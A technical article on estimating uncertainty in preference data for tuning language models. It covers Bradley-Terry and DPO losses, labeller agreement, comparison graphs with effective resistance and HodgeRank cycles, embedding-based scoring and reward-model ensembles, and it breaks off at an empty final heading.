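# Uncertainty estimation for preference tuning of large language models

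## Preference pairs and what uncertainty about them means

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text. Developers take two responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model judge which is better, and adjust the model to favour responses like the better one. Each example in the data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

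Many of these labels are unreliable, and uncertainty estimation is an attempt to identify them. A noisy label contradicts the preference it should have recorded, for instance because the labeller clicked on the wrong response, and a developer can correct it. Correction isn't possible for an ambiguous pair, because careful judges would disagree about which response is better and no single label is right.

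### Collecting the pairs

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 pairs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two responses at a time. They chose the more helpful and honest response, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke the model.

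The rating scale affects the preferences people report. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts a five-point scale, which has a middle option for ties, with the eight-point scale of the early Claude work, which had no middle option and so forced raters to favor one response. Almost everyone then reduces the ratings to chosen and rejected, which discards the strength of the preference.

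The person can be replaced by an AI judge, which is a language model asked which of two responses is better. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, uses scores from GPT-4. Some pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and for an instruction such as "use only lowercase", a few lines of code can check which response complied.

### From labels to a trained model

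To learn from pairs, developers need a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that someone prefers one of them. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\succ$ means "preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is a numerical score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A margin of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.50, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. So even if the scores are correct and annotators are careful, about 27 of every 100 labels will mark the lower-scoring response as preferred when the two scores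 differ by 1.

A reward model is a network that produces the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number, and they train it to minimise

$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the weights of the reward model. A pair with a margin of 0 adds 0.69 to the sum behind this average, a margin of 1 adds 0.31, and a margin of 3 adds 0.05. Swap the label on that last pair and the margin becomes −3, with a loss of 3.05. One wrong label on an easy pair thus weighs as much in the total as some sixty correct ones. In a second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with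 a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the same penalised objective and solved it on paper. The best possible language model $\pi_r$ for a given score $r$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

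where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model from before tuning, $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. That sum is far too expensive to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, though, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

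$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\,\big(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the language model in training, and $g_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely tuning has made response $y$. The quantity $m_\theta$ is again a margin, now computed from probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that tuning has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. The gradient of the loss gives most weight to pairs that the model currently orders against the label,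 including pairs with noisy labels.

Both losses contain only differences between scores. Add a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt and each difference stays as it was:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore give the same margin, 1, and the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 102 and 101. The InstructGPT team fixed the free constant by convention, shifting the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. Because the constant may differ from prompt to prompt, pair data alone cannot show that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. A gap between two reward models' raw scores for one response also doesn't show that the models disagree, because only the margins between responses to the same prompt affect the predicted preferences.

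*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities for each pair match the true share of labels favouring each response, provided that some set of scores can reproduce those shares. If 73% of labels would favour one response, the ideal margin, or score difference, is about 1. If no scores can reproduce the shares, as when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, training settles on the nearest probabilities that scores can produce. With unlimited data, a margin near zero would therefore be a sign that labels for the pair are divided. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the model has to estimate the share from similar pairs.

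### How often labellers agree

Labellers typically agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time, according to Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, while random choices would give 50%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, labellers agreed 72% of the time. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of choices.

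These rates are not strictly comparable. The summarization team left out comparisons on which either judge was indifferent, which raises the figure. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers. Annotators could choose a tie, and the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs.

In the summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting cannot raise agreement on a pair that is a pure toss-up, so at least part of the disagreement came from pairs with a better answer that some labellers missed. The researchers agreed with one another on 65 to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, and their agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Some of that rise may have come from deference, but much of it presumably came from noticing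 an error or settling on what the task required.

### Four reasons why a label may mislead

A slip is a mistake caused by inattention. The obvious way to test for slips is to give the same person the same pair again, but few projects do this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten participants repeat 75 judgments three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a different answer, so not every change was a reversal, and 75 judgments is a small sample.

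Some of these people may not have had a preference to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, or answer without having one. The paper accepts that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are probably stable. In data where people rated the harmfulness of content, dropping the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out in those averages, so the inconsistent raters' answers were systematically skewed.

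The second cause is systematic bias of this kind, which AI judges show clearly. Jha asked three open-weight models to judge MultiPref pairs, then repeated the question with the responses in the opposite order. The verdict reversed on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on 47.2% of 500 pairs; 146 verdicts moved from the first response to the second and just 3 moved the other way. High agreement between judges is weak evidence against bias, because models that share a bias will also agree on its errors. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement above 90% among language models and nearly 80% among people. An independent reward model can help identify suspect labels. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), such a model fairly often scored the rejected response higher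 in public datasets, including UltraFeedback, though less often for code. This check does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

Near ties are the third cause. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of individual labels in MultiPref are ties. Without a tie option, annotators would have had to pick a winner arbitrarily in each case. A small comparison in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) suggests that near ties account for much of the apparent conflict between annotators. Trained in-house annotators and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs, with "same quality" as an option. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a tie and the other chose a winner.

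The last cause is real disagreement, where people read both responses properly and want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labellers preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, excluding pairs where every preference was slight. They read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was the most common reason, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other 53, and there is no fact about which a reader should prefer. Ambiguous prompts accounted for about a fifth of each sample. Errors in the responses, which some labellers catch or mind more than others, appeared in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

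Jha offers a different kind of evidence that tastes really differ, but it is weaker than the reasons for disagreement that Zhang and colleagues catalogued. On the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Labelling errors could account for most of that. If errors are independent, 72% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 17% per label, and at that rate the two groups would name opposite winners on roughly 7.5% of such pairs by chance.

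### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians sort uncertainty by whether anything can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would shrink it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the labels themselves and remains however much the model learns. The usual way to measure the two takes several models, each of which gives a probability $p_k$ that the first response wins:

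$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $K$ is the number of models, $\bar p$ is their average probability and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, which runs from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a coin toss. Suppose two models both answer 0.50. The total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one answers 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is again 0.50 and the total again 1 bit, but each model is nearly sure of itself, so only 0.29 bits count as aleatoric and 0.71 as epistemic.

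Under this scheme, near ties, real disagreement and slips are all aleatoric. Slips are included because no amount of training can predict a random misclick. Epistemic uncertainty comes mostly from gaps in what the model has learned, rather than from the label. For example, a model may have been trained on too little text about Portuguese tax law to judge a pair, even if the pair is labeled correctly.

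The aleatoric and epistemic classes fit preference labels only loosely. Systematic bias belongs to neither class. A consistent bias is easy to learn, so models trained on biased labels will be confident and agree with one another, and both uncertainty measures will be low on the labels that are wrong. Real disagreement between people counts as irreducible only while the model knows nothing about the person asking. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) makes the related point that uncertainty from an underspecified question looks aleatoric until someone asks for clarification, which makes it reducible. Similarly, an annotator's slip is noise to the model, but a developer can check for it by collecting one more label.

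The two uncertainties are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite image classification experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds that measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as models grow, even where the gaps in their training data persist. A high estimate of either uncertainty is a reason to look at a pair again, but a poor guide to what makes the pair uncertain.

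### Why one label is not enough

If a dataset records a single choice of response A over response B, the record is the same whether nearly everyone would choose A, opinion is evenly divided, or nearly everyone would choose B and the labeller made a mistake.

More labels from new people help less than one might expect. Let $p$ be the share of people who truly prefer A and $e$ the rate of slips. The share of labels for A is then

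$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

The probability $q$ that a label favours A is 0.68 if 95% of people prefer A and labellers slip 30% of the time, but also if 70% prefer A and labellers slip 5% of the time. A thousand labels, each from a different person, could not distinguish near-consensus with careless labelling from a real division of opinion. Asking the same people twice could distinguish them, because people would repeat their own answer 58% of the time in the first case and about 90% in the second.

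*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that, in general, when the error rates and the true label probabilities are both unknown, no number of noisy labels can determine either without a further assumption. One such assumption is that each item has a single true label, which labellers sometimes get wrong. Even then, each item needs at least three informative labels, according to earlier work discussed in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023).

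Another approach is to assume that some quantity, such as a labeller's reliability, stays the same across pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey models that give each labeller a reliability $\beta_j$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of DPO) and set the probability of a choice to $\sigma(\beta_j \times \text{margin})$. A single pair is not enough to separate reliability from margin, because a margin of 3 with a reliability of one third gives the same probability, 0.73, as a margin of 1 with a reliability of 1. Over hundreds of pairs, though, a careless labeller's choices differ noticeably from everyone else's.

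Such methods need to know who labelled what, and often only the developer has that information. The summarization team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only its labellers' merged scores, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation between human labellers, notes that developers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators after 2022. Without repeated labels, a method has to get its information from other pairs, as comparison graphs do, or from other models, as ensembles do.

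## Comparison graphs since 1952, and why they fail on ordinary preference data

A comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that someone has compared. The graph makes it possible to check each label against other comparisons without having anyone judge the same pair again. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, a label that puts B above A looks suspicious.

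The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula now known as the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 to score tournaments (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for experiments with few items and many comparisons of each pair, such as taste tests. With that many comparisons per pair, the model gives an error bar for the difference between any two scores.

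### Uncertainty as electrical resistance

Suppose people compare items $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times and choose $i$ in $w_{ij}$ of them. Each item has a score $s_i$, and the Bradley-Terry model sets the chance of choosing $i$ to $p_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The logarithm of the probability of all the observed choices is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j} \big[\, w_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (n_{ij}-w_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij}) \,\big]$$

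and its slope with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j} \big(w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,p_{ij}\big)$$

At the best fit every slope is zero, so the model predicts exactly as many wins for each item as the item really had. Differentiating once more, and using the fact that the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, gives the information matrix $L$, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values:

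$$L_{ij} = -c_{ij} \;\;(i \neq j), \qquad L_{ii} = \sum_{k \neq i} c_{ik}, \qquad c_{ij} = n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

A matrix of this form is a weighted graph Laplacian. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of an edge, and each diagonal entry is the total weight of the edges at a node. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single label. It equals 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 when one item wins 95% of the time. A comparison whose result is nearly certain provides little information about the size of the gap, so about 526 comparisons of the lopsided pair carry as much weight as 100 of the even one.

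In large samples, the inverse of the information matrix gives the variances of the estimates. $L$ has no ordinary inverse, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so statisticians use the pseudoinverse $L^{+}$, which leaves that direction out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s_i - \hat s_j) \approx (e_i - e_j)^{\top} L^{+} (e_i - e_j) = R_{ij}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Physicists call $R_{ij}$ the effective resistance between two points of a circuit. If each edge is a wire of conductance $c_{ij}$ (resistance $1/c_{ij}$), and one unit of current enters at $i$ and leaves at $j$, then the voltages $v$ satisfy $Lv = e_i - e_j$, because the current entering any other node must also leave it. The voltage difference between $i$ and $j$ is $R_{ij}$.

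Take three equally good items, A, B and C, with 100 comparisons per edge. Each edge has weight 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. If the only edge is the one between A and B, the variance of their score difference is 1/25, or 0.04. With the whole triangle, the matrix is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & -25 & -25 \\ -25 & 50 & -25 \\ -25 & -25 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by $e_A - e_B$ gives 75 times the same vector. The pseudoinverse therefore divides that vector by 75, and the variance is 2/75, or about 0.027.

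The improvement comes from indirect evidence. Adding the estimated gap between A and C to the estimated gap between C and B gives a separate estimate of the gap between A and B. Its variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, since the errors on the two edges add up. The best combination weights the two estimates in inverse proportion to their variances, with two thirds on the direct estimate and one third on the indirect one. The result has a variance of 4/9 × 0.04 + 1/9 × 0.08, again about 0.027. The 200 comparisons with C therefore reduce the variance as much as 50 more direct comparisons would. If nobody had compared A with B, the indirect estimate would still be available, with a variance of 0.08.

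A dense graph could therefore help sort uncertain pairs by cause. The variance $R_{ij}$ is epistemic uncertainty, because more comparisons reduce it. A fitted probability near 0.50 with a small variance indicates an ambiguous pair. If the fitted margin is 3 with a standard error of 0.2, a lone label for the lower-scoring response is probably a mistake, since only about 5% of labels should favor that response.

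Han and colleagues checked such error bars on a graph of real tennis matches from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. They kept the graph but simulated the results from known scores, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. For nine pairs of players, including four that had never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true score difference in 93.6 to 96.4% of simulations.

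### Cycles as a second signal

Effective resistance depends on the number of comparisons and how lopsided the fitted probabilities are, but not on whether the comparisons are consistent with each other. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A. Every item wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts 0.50 for every pair. With 100 comparisons per edge, the variance is 0.027, as before, so the error bar is small even though the predictions are wrong.

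Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a way to measure such preference cycles, now known as HodgeRank after its journal publication in 2011. It starts with a number $Y_{ij}$ for each edge, such as the share of votes for $i$ minus the share for $j$, and looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\big(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

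The solution satisfies $\sum_j n_{ij}(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j n_{ij}Y_{ij}$ at every node, which is again a Laplacian equation, with the comparison counts as edge weights. The fitted differences $s_i - s_j$ are the part of the judgments that agrees with a ranking. The remainder is the cyclic part, which sums to zero at every node when weighted by the counts. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original judgments, so the cyclic share can be expressed as a fraction of the total. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

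If each pair has one label, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, then $Y_{AB} = Y_{BC} = Y_{CA} = 1$. A's win over B contributes +1 and its loss to C contributes −1, so its total is zero, and the same is true of B and C. The equations then give all three items the same score, so the ranking part is zero and the data are entirely cyclic.

Reversing the last label to A over C changes the totals to 2, 0 and −2, and the scores to 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The ranking part now accounts for 89% of the squared total. The other 11% remains because a win or loss can't record that A beats C by a larger margin than it beats B. A small cyclic part is therefore normal in binary labels, even when they contain no cycle.

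The wrong label in a single cycle of three can't be identified, because all three labels have the same remainder. Overlapping triangles can narrow it down. For example, if four items have the true order A, B, C, D and each of the six pairs has one label, reversing the label between A and D leaves a least-squares remainder of 1.5 on that label and at most 1 on the others. If the label between neighbours B and C is reversed instead, the six labels fit the order A, C, B, D and there is no cycle. Cycles are therefore better at exposing errors between responses of very different quality than errors between close ones.

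A cycle can arise without any error. Jiang and colleagues point out that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter has a consistent ranking, and that one person who weighs several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. HodgeRank also separates cycles within triangles from cycles that appear only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency lies within triangles, the order of closely ranked items, such as the 27th, 28th and 29th, is doubtful, but the order of items far apart, such as the 4th, 60th and 100th, can still be reliable.

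### One comparison per response

Detours and cycles both require edges that share nodes, and ordinary preference data has almost no such edges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this data with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of different chatbots. The site had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or about 200 for each possible pair. A typical preference dataset has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair.

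Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. Sun and colleagues explain the logarithm by analogy with sorting, since quicksort needs about that many comparisons on average even when every answer is correct. A dataset of 60,000 pairs contains 120,000 responses, so N log N is about 1.4 million, more than twenty times the number of labels. Even connecting all the responses in one graph takes at least N − 1 comparisons, about twice as many as the dataset has.

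The graph is therefore a set of isolated edges, with no cycles. Even the scores have no finite fit, because the loss for a single comparison falls with every increase in the margin and never reaches a minimum. As the margin grows, $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero and the estimated variance becomes infinite too. Han and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that finite scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. A pair with one label fails this condition, and so does a pair with a hundred labels that all favour the same response.

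A penalty on large scores makes the fit finite but doesn't make it informative. If each score has a standard normal prior, which pulls it towards zero, the best margin for an isolated pair is about 0.67, and the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.66. Every pair in the dataset gets these same values, whatever its responses contain, so the fit can't identify which pairs are doubtful.

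Collecting several responses to one prompt does not necessarily solve the problem. Pairs derived from one ranking, as for InstructGPT, or from one set of scores, as in UltraFeedback, are not independent judgments and can never form a cycle. A useful graph needs separate judgments of overlapping pairs, which some projects now obtain from AI judges.

### How dense the graph would have to be

Earlier theory mostly covered graphs in which every item has a similar number of comparisons, or relied on conditions that are hard to verify. In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved a bound for any fixed comparison graph that is sufficiently well connected:

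$$\big|(\hat s_i - \hat s_j) - (s_i - s_j)\big| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{R_{ij}\log N} \;+\; \frac{(\log N)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The spectral gap $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, and it is small when removing a few edges would cut the graph into large pieces. The bound holds for all pairs at once with high probability if the true scores stay within a fixed range and $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log N)^2$. The resistance term is the standard error derived above, enlarged to cover the worst pair. The spectral-gap term accounts for the error from approximating the likelihood with a parabola.

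The spectral gap is zero when the comparison graph consists of isolated edges, so the theorem gives no guarantee. For a random graph, the theorem requires the average number of comparisons per item to exceed $(\log N)^2$ by a factor that grows with $N$, even if all pairs are equally likely to be compared. For 120,000 responses, $(\log N)^2$ is about 137.

Han and colleagues also show that in a well-connected graph with at most one comparison per pair, the resistance between two items depends mainly on how many comparisons each has. For evenly matched items with $d_i$ and $d_j$ comparisons, the variance is roughly $4(1/d_i + 1/d_j)$. Matching the variance of 0.04 from the example above would take about 200 comparisons per response. For 120,000 responses, that means 12 million labels instead of 60,000.

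In their simulations, the worst errors were large even in fairly dense graphs. With 16,384 items and about 96 comparisons per item, the largest error among all pairs averaged 2.31, although the true scores spanned only about 3. Typical errors were much smaller, and the 95% intervals for a sample of pairs contained the true value about 95% of the time. Still, a filter that selects the most extreme pairs will tend to select those with the worst errors.

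Resistance can also understate the error for items with very many comparisons. In an example from Han and colleagues, people compare two items 100 times with each of 2,046 others but never with each other. One of the two is somewhat better than the others and one somewhat worse. Their formula gives a random error of 0.0066 and a systematic error of 0.0075 in the estimated gap between the two, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap only about 80% of the time. The systematic error comes from the 2,046 other items, each of which has only 200 comparisons.

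### Sharing information through text embeddings

Sun and colleagues avoid the need for a dense graph by computing each response's score from its known features instead of fitting a separate score for each one. The statistician Springall proposed this approach in 1973. It is similar to how a sports analyst might rate a new team from its players and budget. For text, the features can be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response.

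In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, $r(x,y) = w^{\top}\varphi(x,y)$. Let $d_k$ be the features of the chosen response in pair $k$ minus those of the rejected one. The margin is $w^{\top}d_k$, and fitting $w$ is ordinary logistic regression on these differences. The information matrix $I$, and the variance of the margin for any pair with feature difference $d$, are

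$$I = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,d_k d_k^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w^{\top}d) \approx d^{\top} I^{-1} d$$

If every response had a single feature of its own, $d_k$ would be $e_i - e_j$, $I$ would be the Laplacian $L$, and the variance would again be the effective resistance. Shared features connect comparisons here, as shared nodes do in a graph. The Bayesian linear heads in some reward models use the same formula.

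Suppose that 400 isolated pairs of about equal quality differ by one unit of conciseness and in nothing else. The information about the weight on conciseness is 400 × 0.25 = 100, so its variance is 0.01. A new pair that differs by one unit also has a variance of 0.01, even though nobody has compared either response before. A pair that differs by five units has a variance of 0.25. If a pair differs in a feature that never varied within the training pairs, its variance is infinite, as it should be, because the data has no bearing on that feature. Like the entropy measures, though, this variance stays low when labellers share a bias.

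Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity measure that covers both situations. It is low when two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test responses. When each item has its own score, the measure equals the spectral gap of the comparison graph, and when scores are linear in features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. They trained linear scoring functions on Llama 3.1 8B embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from a strong reward model.

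| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better results than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, and its connectivity to the test prompts was much higher. But PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and not the lowest accuracy, and four datasets are too few to establish a relationship between connectivity and accuracy. Connectivity also describes a whole dataset, so it can't identify individual bad labels.

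Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained on fixed embeddings recovers the true score differences as the number of pairs grows, if the score is a smooth function of the embedding. The guarantee is weak at realistic dataset sizes. The main factor in their error bound shrinks like $n^{-a/(a+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the length of the embedding and $a$ is larger for smoother scores. With $a = 4$ and $d = 2{,}048$, doubling the data reduces this factor by about 0.1%. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the approach works with tens of thousands of pairs.

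### Comparisons across prompts

Once the score depends on features, the two responses mathematically need not answer the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the shorter published version of their work, tested pairs drawn across prompts. They used six language models to generate responses to the prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models labelled the pairs in place of annotators, with random errors that were more frequent when the two scores were closer. After training on 40,000 labelled pairs, each new reward model picked the best of 500 responses to a test prompt, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored its choice.

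Training on pairs from different prompts gave better choices than training on pairs from the same prompt. To find out why, the team generated ten responses per prompt and built two more datasets. In the first, each same-prompt pair contained the two middle-ranked responses. Training on these pairs often produced a reward model of little use, and comparisons across prompts helped substantially. In the second, each pair contained the best and worst responses, and the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen responses to one prompt had score gaps about as small as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets contain many near ties.

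Wider gaps help partly because annotators mislabel fewer pairs. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators favour the better response 67.5% of the time. If average scores also vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, drawing pairs across prompts raises that share to 72.5%.

Wider gaps can also make each label more informative. If scores depend on one shared feature, the information in a comparison is proportional to $m^2p(1-p)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two scores and $p$ is the probability that the first response is preferred. This is greatest at a margin of about 2.4, where it is about seven times as large as at 0.5. If every response has its own score, the information is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred.

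The graph itself explains little of the improvement, because with one comparison per response, most of the graph is in disconnected pieces whether or not the pairs cross prompts. In the same experiments, a classifier trained only on whether each response had won or lost, without the pairings, usually beat the Bradley-Terry model, though the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

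Comparisons across prompts may be much harder for human annotators than for the simulated ones. A reward model can always compare its score for a poem with its score for tax advice, but it is unclear what a person would mean by preferring one to the other. Even the difference between those scores may be partly arbitrary, because training on same-prompt pairs leaves the scores for each prompt free to shift by a constant. Those constants cancel in the final test, which compared responses to a single prompt, so the gain in ranking was real for the simulated annotators. The experiments used no human labels, so how consistently people would make comparisons across prompts is still unknown.

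## Ensembles of reward models since 2017, and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task with some variation, such as different starting weights or different samples of the data. The models should give a response similar scores if the data determine how good it is, but may extrapolate differently if the data don't, so the spread of their scores is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Unlike a comparison graph, an ensemble can provide this estimate for an isolated pair with a single label.

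### From several scores to an interval

Suppose $K$ reward models score response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r_k(x,y)$ be the score from model $k$. The mean score and the spread are

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

An interval for the score runs from $\bar r - \kappa u$ to $\bar r + \kappa u$, where $\kappa$ is a positive number that sets its width. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, converts the intervals of two responses into bounds on the preference probability by taking the smallest and largest plausible margins:

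$$p_{\text{low}} = \sigma\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_2 - \kappa(u_1+u_2)\big), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \sigma\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_2 + \kappa(u_1+u_2)\big)$$

Suppose three reward models score response A at 1, 2 and 3, and response B at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The means are 2 and 1, and the spreads are 1 and 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the margin lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and the probability that A is preferred lies between 0.38 and 0.92. The probability interval includes 0.50, so it looks doubtful which response is preferred.

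Yet all three models prefer A, with margins of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The spread of these margins is only 0.5, which gives a probability between 0.62 and 0.82. The wider interval allows for a model that both overrates A and underrates B, but here the models that score A highly also score B highly. The spread of the margins is therefore more informative for judging a pair than the spreads of the two separate scores.

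### Why scores need centring

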